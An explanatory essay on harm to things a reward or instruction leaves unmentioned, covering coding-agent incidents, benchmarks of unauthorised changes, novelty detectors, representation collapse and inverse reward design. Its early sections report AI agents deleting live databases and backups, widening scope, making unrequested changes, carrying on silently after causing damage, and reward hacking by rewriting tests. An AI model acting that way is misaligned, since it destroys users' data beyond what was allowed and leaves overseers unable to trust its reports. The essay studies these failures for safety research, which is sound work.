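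In 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the instruction confined the agent to the test copy.

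The 290 public reports gathered from February 2024 to March 2026 in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) include many smaller cases. One agent installing a server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, which destroyed the user's other server configurations and access tokens. Another, trying to fix a missing header file, removed the entire set of tools for building the software. Of the 207 reports that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% concerned files outside the project folder.

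The causes are more mixed than these examples suggest. In 50 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the model understood the task but widened its scope, which is the category closest to omission. In 56, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, so the user had mentioned what went wrong. The categories overlap, and they don't match the distinction between mentioned and omitted features very well. For example, in one "wrong scope" case the user had stated the limit, telling the agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project code.

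Some damage to things an instruction doesn't mention results from simple error. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because the command line reads an unprotected tilde as that directory. The instruction did not mention the home directory, but a complete instruction would probably not have prevented the mistake.

### Counting unrequested changes

Incident reports leave out uneventful runs, so they can't show how often failures occur. Benchmarks can, at least for their own tasks. *SABench*, introduced in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), has 201 office tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program flags every other change, apart from trivial ones such as marking an answered message as read. Eleven models each attempted every task once, and made unauthorised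 changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal.

Many of these came from tasks that were ambiguous by design. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two such emails. If the agent changes anything before asking which email the user meant, that counts as a violation. Such a violation is a failure to identify something the user did mention, so it is poor evidence about omission. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

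Of 1,716 runs on the unambiguous tasks, 239 did not achieve what the user asked for and about 145 made an unauthorised change, with 85 doing both. By this rough comparison, failure on the mentioned goal was more common, but it wasn't necessarily more harmful. Some of the 239 runs only ended in an unnecessary question, while some of the 145 sent messages to outsiders.

Unauthorised changes are also not always unwelcome. In one task, the agent has to answer a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models also commented on the linked internal ticket, which some employers would appreciate. When three people judged 106 sample changes, they reached no clear majority on 28 of them.

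Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, looked for clearer damage. They started from 200 command-line tasks. One model made small, harmless-looking edits to a task and wrote a test for a specific kind of damage. A second model then attempted the edited task, which became a candidate if the model both finished it and caused the damage. The researchers kept the 150 of 1,046 candidates that scored highest for quality.

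One of these tasks is to write a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the source file. Much like driving across the lava, this was the shortest way to satisfy the instruction, which didn't mention preserving the file.

Four stronger models, none of them used to build the benchmark, completed 95.1% of the tasks on average. In 58.2% of all runs, they completed the task and also caused the damage. This shows that the harm persists in more capable models, but it doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which some agent had already done harm.

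### Does mentioning a thing protect it?

If omission causes the damage, stating the limits should reduce it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 76 pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent was permitted to do. Three models running in Claude Code, a coding program, overstepped in 0 to 3.9% of tasks with the paragraph and in 15.8 to 21.1% without it.

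This is the most direct evidence that omission matters, but it did not hold up well at a larger scale. The researchers had picked the 76 tasks by hand. In a set of 500 that also varied the wording, files and distractions, the difference shrank to about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The software around the model had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of tasks in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code.

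Ji and colleagues varied how precisely an instruction named its target, such as which branch of the code to delete, while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that took the correct action and did nothing more fell from 67.9% with an exact target to 8.6% with the vaguest description. Even with an exact target, agents went beyond the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, though some of the instructions with exact targets were vague in other ways.

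*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful code changes by agents, undoing each block in turn and rerunning the tests. On a standard set of Python tasks, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, against about 14% for human developers. Under a stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour, agents had the larger share of unneeded blocks. Agents write much longer changes than people, but most of the extra length on these tasks was tests and documentation, which a user may well want.

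### Which failures get counted

All these agent benchmarks mainly test for unrequested changes. They are not designed to measure reward hacking, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes, where the harm begins with a feature the reward mentions. A fair estimate of how failures divide between omitted and mentioned features would have to count such cases under mentioned features. Zhong and colleagues do include some of them, classified as models pursuing the wrong goal.

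Collections of incidents are selective in other ways. An incident is included only if somebody notices the damage, blames the agent and writes about it in public. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from issue trackers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A deleted folder is easier to report than a badly weighted reward that makes every answer slightly worse, because the reward causes no single event that somebody could describe. Zhong and colleagues also excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, which removes some harm that the instruction did mention. These effects all exaggerate the share of failures that fall on omitted features.

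There is also a bias in the other direction, because unflagged damage to things nobody monitors is the least likely to be reported. Much of that damage presumably falls on omitted features. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, so a user who wasn't looking at the affected files may never have found out.

The claim that failures fall mostly on omitted features therefore has only weak support. For hand-written rewards, it rests on three or four harmful proxies out of five, all invented for one study. For language-model agents, unrequested damage is common enough to be a problem, but none of these studies measures harm to both mentioned and omitted features, and the closest comparisons don't show that most failures fall on omitted ones. The claim is safest where designers have weighted and measured the mentioned features well, because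 any large loss that remains must then come from features they left out.

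## What does a novelty detector miss when it watches only reward-relevant features?

A novelty detector can warn of damage to an omitted feature only if the damage, or its cause, changes something the detector measures. Suppose the detector represents a state $s$ as $\psi(s)$ and gives it the score $g(\psi(s))$. If two states have the same representation, so that $\psi(s) = \psi(s')$, they get the same score for any function $g$. More training data or a better formula would change $g$, but the scores would still be equal, and any threshold would put both states on the same side.

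Two states with the same representation get the same novelty score. This is nearly trivial and requires no assumptions about rewards or neural networks. It causes a problem only when a dangerous state has the same representation as a common one. The detector must then either miss the dangerous state or raise a false alarm whenever the common one occurs.

### Lava on the grid

Alice's proxy reward applies the same penalty to every move, so it distinguishes cells only by whether they are grass or the target. A detector restricted to those two features represents a target cell as (1, 0) and a grass cell as (0, 1). Dirt and lava cells are both (0, 0) because they are neither. The robot crossed dirt throughout training, so the detector treats lava as familiar. With separate indicators for target, grass, dirt and lava, dirt becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and lava (0, 0, 0, 1), and the distance between them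 is $\sqrt{2}$.

One detector that Mittag and colleagues compare uses a rescaled squared distance, which turns these descriptions into scores. Suppose 70% of the training cells were dirt, 25% grass and 5% target, and the correction $\lambda$ is 0.01.

| Cell | Score from target and grass | Score from target, grass and dirt | Score from all four indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
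| Grass | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Target | 15.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Lava | 0.4 | 35.0 | 135.0 |

When the detector watches only two features, lava ties with dirt for the lowest score on the grid, and the target has the highest. A threshold low enough to flag lava would therefore stop the robot on every cell, including the target. When the detector watches all four indicators, any threshold between 17 and 134 flags only lava.

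A detector can flag lava that Alice never foresaw if it has an indicator for dirt as well as for grass and target. Every training cell was one of those three, so a cell that is none of them stands out. The restricted detector has no indicator for dirt and recognizes it only as the absence of grass and target, so it can't distinguish dirt from lava or anything else Alice didn't think of. She had no reason to mention dirt in the reward, since it is the one terrain she is indifferent to.

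Even with a whole history of states, a detector that watches only reward-relevant features cannot distinguish two histories while those features match. The features may differ later, however. If lava destroys a robot, its progress towards the target stops, and a detector that tracks task performance will register the change, but too late to save the robot.

### Representations learned from reward

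A modern agent usually receives camera images rather than a list of terrain types, and a network called an encoder compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers. Whether lava and dirt get the same numbers depends on how engineers train the encoder.

One method deliberately keeps only what bears on reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, based it on bisimulation, a way of deciding when two states are equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they yield the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. No sequence of actions could then distinguish them by the rewards that follow. A softer version measures how far two states are from being bisimilar:

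$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \left[ (1-c)\,|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)| + c\,W_1(P_{s_i}^a, P_{s_j}^a; d) \right].$$

The term with $R$ compares the immediate rewards. The term with $W_1$ compares the distributions of next states, by the least distance probability must move to turn one into the other. The constant $c$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues train the encoder so that the distance between two lists of numbers matches $d$.

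An encoder that keeps only reward-relevant features is meant to ignore distractions. Most of what a car's cameras record, such as cloud shapes and architectural detail, has no bearing on driving, but an encoder trained to reconstruct the image has to store it. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with unrelated videos playing in the background, and it clearly outperformed reconstruction-based methods. In a highway simulation, a car using their method drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the pixels.

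The reward determines what counts as a distraction. Zhang and colleagues show that an ideal bisimulation representation keeps only the factors that influence present or future reward. An encoder they trained for a walking robot also worked when they changed the task to standing or running. But they point out that it wouldn't carry over to picking up objects, because objects don't affect a reward for walking and the encoder would leave them out. A novelty detector built on the same encoder would therefore have little information about an object in the robot's path, unless the object affected the robot's walking.

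Under Alice's proxy reward, a step onto lava costs the same as a step onto dirt. If the robot could drive on from lava as it does from dirt, the two cells would be bisimilar and the distance between them would be zero. If lava destroys the robot, it never collects the 10 points for the target, so the correct distance is positive. But the encoder learns from transitions on the training grids, none of which involved lava. Until something supplies the information that lava behaves differently, the method has no reason to separate it from dirt. (A real encoder may still give lava unusual numbers by accident, because its training puts no constraint on images of lava at all.)

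A robot can cross a flower bed and still reach its target as quickly as ever. Under a reward for speed, an intact bed and a flattened one are therefore bisimilar, no matter how much the robot has learned about what its wheels do to flowers.

Researchers already measure novelty in this kind of space, although for a different purpose. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, give an agent a bonus for reaching states that are novel by a bisimulation distance, so that it explores without chasing changes in texture or lighting. They cite a bound on the greatest distance between any two states,

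$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T} \max_{s_i, s_j} |r_{s_i} - r_{s_j}|,$$

where $c_R$ and $c_T$ are the weights on the rewards and on the next states. If every state has the same reward, all distances are zero. In a yard with nothing but dirt and lava, where each step costs 1, no cell would be any more novel than another.

Liang and colleagues treat this collapse as a technical problem, since an agent may go a long time without reward. They replace the rewards in the formula with samples from a learned predictor, whose random errors keep the distances above zero on average. This may be enough to keep the encoder learning, but there is no reason for random errors to place lava further from dirt than one patch of dirt is from another.

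### When the restricted detector does raise an alarm

A hazard that the reward never mentions can still push a reward-relevant feature to an unusual value. Suppose Alice's robot recognises grass with a sensor that measures how soft the ground is. The sensor read between 0 and 1 throughout training, but lava gives a reading of 5. The reward mentions only grass and the target, yet a detector that monitors the sensor would flag the lava at once. Whether a detector restricted to reward-relevant features works can therefore depend on how those features happen to be measured. A sensor that reported only "grass" or "not grass" would not show that the lava was unusual.

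Competition for resources is likely to leave clues of this kind, because what the agent takes from omitted features goes into mentioned ones. The recommendation service that started at (1, 1, 7, 7) ended with revenue and engagement at about 7 each. If both had always been near 1, a detector that monitored only those two attributes would flag the new values as very unusual, even though it had no information about the loss of diversity. But it would also raise an alarm at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best outcome available. Indifference may leave no clues at all, since a robot that flattens flowers on its usual route can still arrive at its usual time.

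Experiments with language models provide good evidence for the exception. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose internal representation keeps information that predicts people's choices and discards as much of the rest as possible. They then used a rescaled distance, like the one in the grid example, to measure how far each answer lay from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning.

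In tests with four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that exploited flaws in the reward model lay much further out than normal ones. Miao and colleagues could flag an answer when a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training, which improved the finished models.

A detector restricted to preference-relevant features caught reward hacking. Miao and colleagues did not find the same pattern in a standard reward model, so removing irrelevant information apparently improved the detector. One would expect this for reward hacking in the narrow sense, but the test has less bearing on omitted features. GPT-4 decided which answers were hacked by looking for common patterns of reward hacking. If an answer did harm in a way that had never influenced anyone's choice, the reward model would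 be trained to discard the information that revealed the harm.

### What classifiers discard

The closest measurements of what a narrow representation misses come from image classifiers. Classifiers learn from labels instead of rewards, but the situation is similar because training favours features that distinguish the labels and does little to preserve other features.

Researchers mostly report two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. FPR@95 is the share of novel images that a detector wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better, and guessing would miss 95% of the novel images.

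Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They tested whether a detector using the network's features could recognise dogs as novel. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The difference between a cat and a dog had no effect on the network's success in training, just as the difference between dirt and lava has no effect on Alice's proxy.

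Dogs and cats are a favourable example for the argument, but Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each network they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and novel images, which no real detector has. Even the oracle made errors on the harder sets of novel images, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any detector that uses those features. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle could only draw a straight boundary between the two groups and a curved one might do better. Still, the errors are a fair sign that the features had lost some of the information. Larger networks trained on more varied images lost less, though the largest still had an irreducible error above 5% on the hardest set.

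Li and colleagues distinguish this loss from a different problem, in which the features contain the relevant information but mix it with much that is irrelevant. When they kept only the directions that best revealed a given kind of novelty, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions differed between kinds of novelty. In one network, the 32 directions chosen for unfamiliar objects made the detector worse at recognising textures and wildlife. A designer who knew the hazard in advance could choose the right features to monitor, but she could also include the hazard in the reward.

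Many detectors flag images that the classifier cannot label confidently. Such a detector can't recover what the classifier's features have lost, because the network computes its confidence from those features. Across 14 networks, detectors of this type missed over 60% of novel images on average. Li and colleagues also tried adding an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as novel but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Similarly, if Alice trained a hazard detector on rocks and puddles, it might also miss lava.

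A detector's failure to flag a novel input doesn't prove that its representation has lost information. Generative models learn the distribution of whole images without labels, so their training doesn't favor discarding information that is irrelevant to a label. Li and colleagues found that these models can also fail badly at detecting novelty, and that modeling the familiar images better doesn't reliably improve detection.

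### Digits among tissue slides

The loss ought to be worst when everything in training has something in common. For example, a network that classifies slides of colon tissue never has to recognise that an image is a tissue slide. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this. They divide an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine the label within the training set, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the general kind of image. The network produces a representation $z$ that is sufficient to predict the label $y$ and that minimises

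$$I(x_d x_y; z) - \beta\, I(z; y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of prediction relative to compression. All the training images come from one domain, so $x_d$ does not help predict $y$. Storing $x_d$ would raise the first term without improving the second. The best representation therefore contains no information about $x_d$, that is, $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

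The theorem assumes that class and domain features are statistically independent and that the network compresses as far as it can. In practice, neither assumption holds exactly. The mutual information is also an average over training images, so it doesn't determine which numbers a network will produce for an image from another domain. The theorem explains why training doesn't favor keeping domain features, but only experiments can show how much domain information a network loses.

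Yang and colleagues ran such experiments on eleven datasets, each from a single domain. They trained on about two-thirds of each dataset's classes, then tested novelty detectors on the remaining classes and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits, street numbers, landscapes and chest X-rays. Some of their results for colon tissue follow.

| Detector | Unseen tissue classes missed | Foreign images missed |
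|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.0% | 61.2% |
| Rescaled distance | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Pretrained features alone | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| Filter, then ReAct | 40.6% | 0.7% |
| Filter, then rescaled distance | 40.4% | 6.9% |

ReAct trims unusually strong activations and then scores the classifier's output. It missed more foreign images, such as handwritten digits, than unseen types of tissue, even though a person can easily tell a digit from a tissue slide.

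The filter is the first stage of a two-stage detector. It uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images, and flags an image that lies too far from its neighbours in the training set. Its threshold accepts 99% of the training images. Images that pass go on to ReAct, which uses the classifier's own features. With the filter, misses on foreign images fell from 61.2% to 0.7%, while misses on unseen tissue hardly changed.

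Pretrained features are not enough on their own. Across ten of the datasets, a detector using only these features missed an average of 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from unseen classes in the same domain. The features were enough to identify an image as a tissue slide, but not to recognize that the kind of tissue was unfamiliar. For the same reason, a detector for Alice's robot might need one stage that monitors terrain in general and another that monitors the features of the task.

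In the colon experiment, the rescaled distance missed only 12.5% of foreign images using features from the same classifier as ReAct, so the features had not collapsed completely. They still held much of the information, and ReAct failed to use it. On photographs of food, though, the same distance missed 52.1%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly, and that a detector can perform badly even when the information is present.

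Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying a nearest-neighbour detector to the same network, DINOv2, before and after training it to classify a single domain. On average, training raised the share of foreign images the detector missed from 0.9% to 25.4%, but lowered the share of unseen classes it missed from 79.7% to 61.9%.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes a milder form of collapse. Training concentrates the variation in a network's features along the few directions that separate the classes and shrinks it along all the others. In six of eight datasets, the effective number of directions was roughly the number of classes. The exceptions, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, varied so much within each class that the networks kept many more directions. Foreign images still tended to stand out in the shrunken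 directions, so a weak signal remained. When the researchers also trained the network to reproduce some of DINOv2's general features, the share of foreign images that three distance-based detectors missed fell by 11 to 13 percentage points.

### Features that a small weight hides

Information can also disappear at the last step of a classifier, where the network multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights help to separate the known classes but also suppress features that could reveal an unknown object. Similarly, a weight of zero in a linear reward hides the reading of a lava indicator.

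COSTARR compares an image with the average for its predicted class, using the features both before and after weighting. One test used 40 known images from an ImageNet class and the 40 unknown images that the network had most confidently assigned to that class. The network's ordinary score averaged 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unknown ones, so it was hard to tell the two groups apart. The COSTARR score averaged 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones. The method needs no new training, so it would be an easy remedy where the software records a feature and the reward ignores it. It can't help if an earlier layer has discarded the feature.

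To detect a feature the encoder never learned, a detector has to return to the raw input. In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) start from an observation in earlier work that most detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. An image with all the familiar features plus something strange can therefore pass as normal. They use a type of network whose calculation for any one image reduces to a single linear map, which shows what parts of the image the network used. The less this map matches the image, the higher the novelty score, which they add to an ordinary score based on familiar features.

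The combination reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. Its average AUROC over eight benchmarks was 95.3%, against 93.8% for the next-best method. But on images of small manufacturing defects it reached only 89.3%, while a method specialised for such defects reached 99.1%. Looking for unexplained parts of the input therefore helps modestly overall. It also brings back the clouds and shadows that bisimulation was meant to remove, because the detector can't explain those either.

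### From labels to rewards

The exact argument also applies to rewards, because inputs with identical representations get identical scores. The size of the losses measured in classifiers may not carry over.

An agent usually needs more information to act than its reward mentions. Alice's reward doesn't mention walls, but a robot that couldn't distinguish a wall from open ground would never reach the target. Its internal features will therefore include walls, and perhaps enough about surfaces in general to make lava look unusual. A detector that uses those features is less restricted than one that uses only target and grass. The classifier results probably overstate the danger for a detector that uses an agent's learned features, and probably understate it for one that uses only the short list of features in the reward formula, because that list omits everything else.

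Classifier tests also count every missed unfamiliar image as one error, regardless of its consequences. For a robot, an unfamiliar kind of gravel may be harmless while lava is not, so a detector with a low miss rate could still miss the lava. Unlike a classifier, which doesn't affect which images it receives, a robot influences what it encounters, and its pursuit of reward can steer it onto lava.

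A direct test on an agent would need a hazard in a feature that the proxy reward omits, and detectors that differ only in their representation. No published experiment appears to have combined the two. (One version of the original lava simulation used classifier features, but it tested a way of planning and not a detector.)

Existing benchmarks do not test what a detector misses when it watches only reward-relevant features. Mittag and colleagues use anomalies such as corrupted observations, delays, stuck actuators and altered dynamics, but no hazards that leave the reward unchanged. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. In its only pixel-based environment, a simple version of the game Breakout, every detector receives the same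 random compression of about 1,600 pixel values into 128 numbers. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it cannot show how the choice of representation affects detection.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, come closer. In their benchmark, a novice agent that has mastered its training tasks meets unfamiliar ones and must decide at each step whether to hand control to an expert. It can base this decision on the state and its own internal features. They compared 23 methods, including novelty detection, in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible. But the reward function is the same in training and testing, and they score each method by that reward minus a penalty for asking for help, so flattening flowers on the way to the goal would not lower an agent's score.

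The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train an agent on grids without lava, then add both lava and some harmless new terrain. They could run the same detector on the reward's own features, the agent's internal features and the raw terrain, and count how often it stops the agent before it reaches lava and how often it stops it unnecessarily. The detector could not recognize lava from the reward's own features, since lava and dirt would look identical. It might or might not recognize lava from the agent's internal features.

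## How does inverse reward design handle a hazard the designer never thought of?

Inverse reward design changes how the robot uses Alice's reward, whereas a novelty detector leaves the reward as she wrote it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat a proxy reward as evidence about the intended one and interpret it in light of the environment it was written for. Alice was satisfied with the routes the robot took in training, so the robot can infer that they were good. It can't infer anything about lava, because the training grids contained none.

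The researchers compare this with how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that the others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would probably have said "all". What a remark conveys depends on what else the speaker could have said. The robot can learn from Alice's grass penalty because, without it, the robot would have driven over lawns in front of her. It can't infer anything from the lack of a lava penalty, since adding one would have changed nothing she saw.

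### A model of the designer

To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the more intended reward it earns in training:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right), \qquad \tilde\phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]$$

- $\tilde w$ is the list of weights in the proxy reward, and $w^*$ the list in the intended reward.
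- $\tilde M$ is the training environment.
- $\xi$ is a route, and $\phi(\xi)$ gives the total of each feature along it.
- $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the probability that a robot with the proxy reward takes route $\xi$ in training.
- $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the feature totals over those routes, so $w^{*\top} \tilde\phi$ is the intended reward that the proxy earns in training.
- $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best one available.

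Bayes' rule turns this model around. It gives the posterior, which is the probability that the intended weights are $w$ once the robot has received the proxy:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)} \, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta \, w^\top \phi_v\right) dv$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, or how plausible the weights $w$ were before Alice wrote anything. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy $v$ she could have written, where $\phi_v$ is the average feature totals that $v$ would produce in training. Because we divide by $\tilde Z(w)$, a hypothesis about Alice's wishes gains support only if her proxy serves those wishes well compared with the alternatives.

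To see how the inference works, suppose that on a training grid the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses 3 cells of grass, while a detour takes 8 steps on dirt. Alice chooses a proxy that subtracts 2 for each grass cell, which sends the robot on the detour, over one that ignores grass, which sends it straight across.

If she minds grass, with a weight of −2, her proxy earns 2 and the other proxy would have earned 0. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of her choice under the model is $e^2/(e^2 + e^0)$, or 88%. If she doesn't mind grass, her proxy earns 2 but the other would have earned 6, and the probability of her choice falls to 2%. A robot that started out undecided between the two hypotheses should now be 98% sure that she minds grass.

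Each hypothesis can also include a lava weight. The training grid contains no lava, so the lava total is zero whichever proxy the robot optimises. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z(w)$, and Alice's proxy is equally likely whatever the lava weight is. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. Weights of −10, 0 and +10 that were equally likely before she wrote the proxy are equally likely afterwards.

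### When the designer was not paying attention

The same formula gives a worse answer about vases. Suppose that the robot broke a vase on every training run, that a slightly different proxy would have prevented this, and that Alice never noticed. The total of broken vases is 1 under her proxy and 0 under the alternative, so the weight on broken vases no longer drops out. The robot counts her choice of proxy as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases. Inverse reward design can therefore make a robot overconfident about a hazard that was present in training but overlooked, although it makes the robot cautious about hazards that were absent.

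Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple and that real designers may err systematically. A model from Merker and colleagues, who infer rewards from demonstrations, could help. It replaces the single $\beta$ with a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature, which measures how much attention the person paid to that feature. If $\beta_i$ is zero for vases, the vase weight disappears from the calculation, just as the lava weight does, and the robot stays uncertain. But the robot then needs some way to know which features Alice was neglecting.

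### Uncertainty alone does not stop the robot

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the three lava weights and faces the original choice between a direct route over one lava cell and a detour on dirt.

| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises expected reward compares 6 with 2 and drives into the lava. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning for expected reward under a range of weights is the same as planning with their average. Here the average lava weight is zero, which is what Alice wrote, so the inference has not changed the robot's behaviour.

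They therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and chooses the route

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi),$$

which is the one whose reward is highest under the least favourable weights in the sample. On this grid the comparison is −4 against 2, so the robot takes the detour.

Training supplied no information about lava, so this caution comes entirely from the prior. If the possible weights were −3, 0 and +3, the worst case for the direct route would be 3, and even the cautious robot would cross. If they were −20, 0 and +5, the average weight would be −5, and even the robot that maximises expected reward would go around. Someone therefore has to allow for the possibility that an untested feature is very bad. This is much easier than thinking of lava, because one wide prior can cover every untested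 feature at once.

### Worst compared with what?

One weakness of worst-case planning is that the robot's choice may depend on where the zero of the reward scale lies. The zero point doesn't affect the choice of a robot that maximises expected reward.

Suppose the robot scores each route relative to the detour. The detour then scores 0 under every lava weight, and the direct route scores −6, 4 or 14. The direct route's worst case is −6, below the detour's 0, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot instead scores each route relative to the direct one, the direct route scores 0 under every weight and the detour scores 6, −4 or −14. The detour's worst case is now −14, so the robot drives into the lava, even though its beliefs about lava haven't changed. Unless one route is better under every plausible weight, the rule picks whichever route is the baseline.

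The zero therefore has to stand for something reasonably safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in a preliminary comparison:

- The robot's initial state. A robot that is very unsure about everything else will then tend to stay where it is.
- The average feature totals from training. A robot in doubt will then prefer routes that resemble the ones it would have taken in training.
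- A quantity that reflects all the routes available, so that a route scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every plausible set of weights.

The training average worked best. The researchers think this was because the test grids were so similar to the training grids that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. The training average for Alice's robot contains no lava, so the robot makes the same decision as in the table above. Later work on flawed proxies also measures reward from a reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, shifts the proxy so that it averages zero under a reference policy.

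The preliminary comparison also covered a more cautious rule, which takes the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. This made a bigger difference than the reference point did, probably because the robot works with a limited sample of weights. Judging a whole route requires a single sampled set of weights that is pessimistic about every dangerous terrain, whereas judging each step separately allows a different set to be used for each terrain.

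### Lavaland

The main experiments took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid based on Alice's problem. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal robot, which optimised the proxy, with robots that combined inverse reward design and worst-case planning. They measured the share of runs in which a robot entered a lava cell.

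That measure suits the question but is a lenient one, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made terrain indicators. One of these conditions closely matched the grid above, with a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The robot that used inverse reward design avoided the lava more reliably than the literal robot.

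The other condition modeled reward hacking. The robot had two sensors, each of which reported grass, dirt or target. On lava, one sensor reported grass and the other reported a target, but they always agreed in training, so training can't show which sensor Alice's reward should follow. With a target worth 10 and grass worth −2, a lava cell is worth −2 if the reward should follow the first sensor and 10 if it should follow the second, while a real target is worth 10 either way. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the second sensor would drive to the nearest lava. The worst-case planner preferred a cell that both sensors reported as a target, and it again drove to lava less often than the literal robot.

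This second hazard disturbed features that the reward did mention, and a novelty detector that monitored both sensors could have caught it when their readings disagreed. Inverse reward design handles both kinds of failure in the same way, because in each case the robot is unsure which of several rewards is correct when all of them would have led to the same behaviour in training.

### Avoiding lava without a word for it

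Giving the robot a lava indicator is unrealistic if nobody thought of lava, so in the other two conditions it had only 50-dimensional observations of the terrain. Alice had in mind a reward of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To specify it, she either fitted a linear reward directly to 1,000 sampled observations of the three terrains, or trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target and then rewarded each category.

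When Alice fitted her reward to the raw observations, the results followed essentially the same pattern as with indicators. The robot using inverse reward design avoided lava even though nothing in its software referred to lava.

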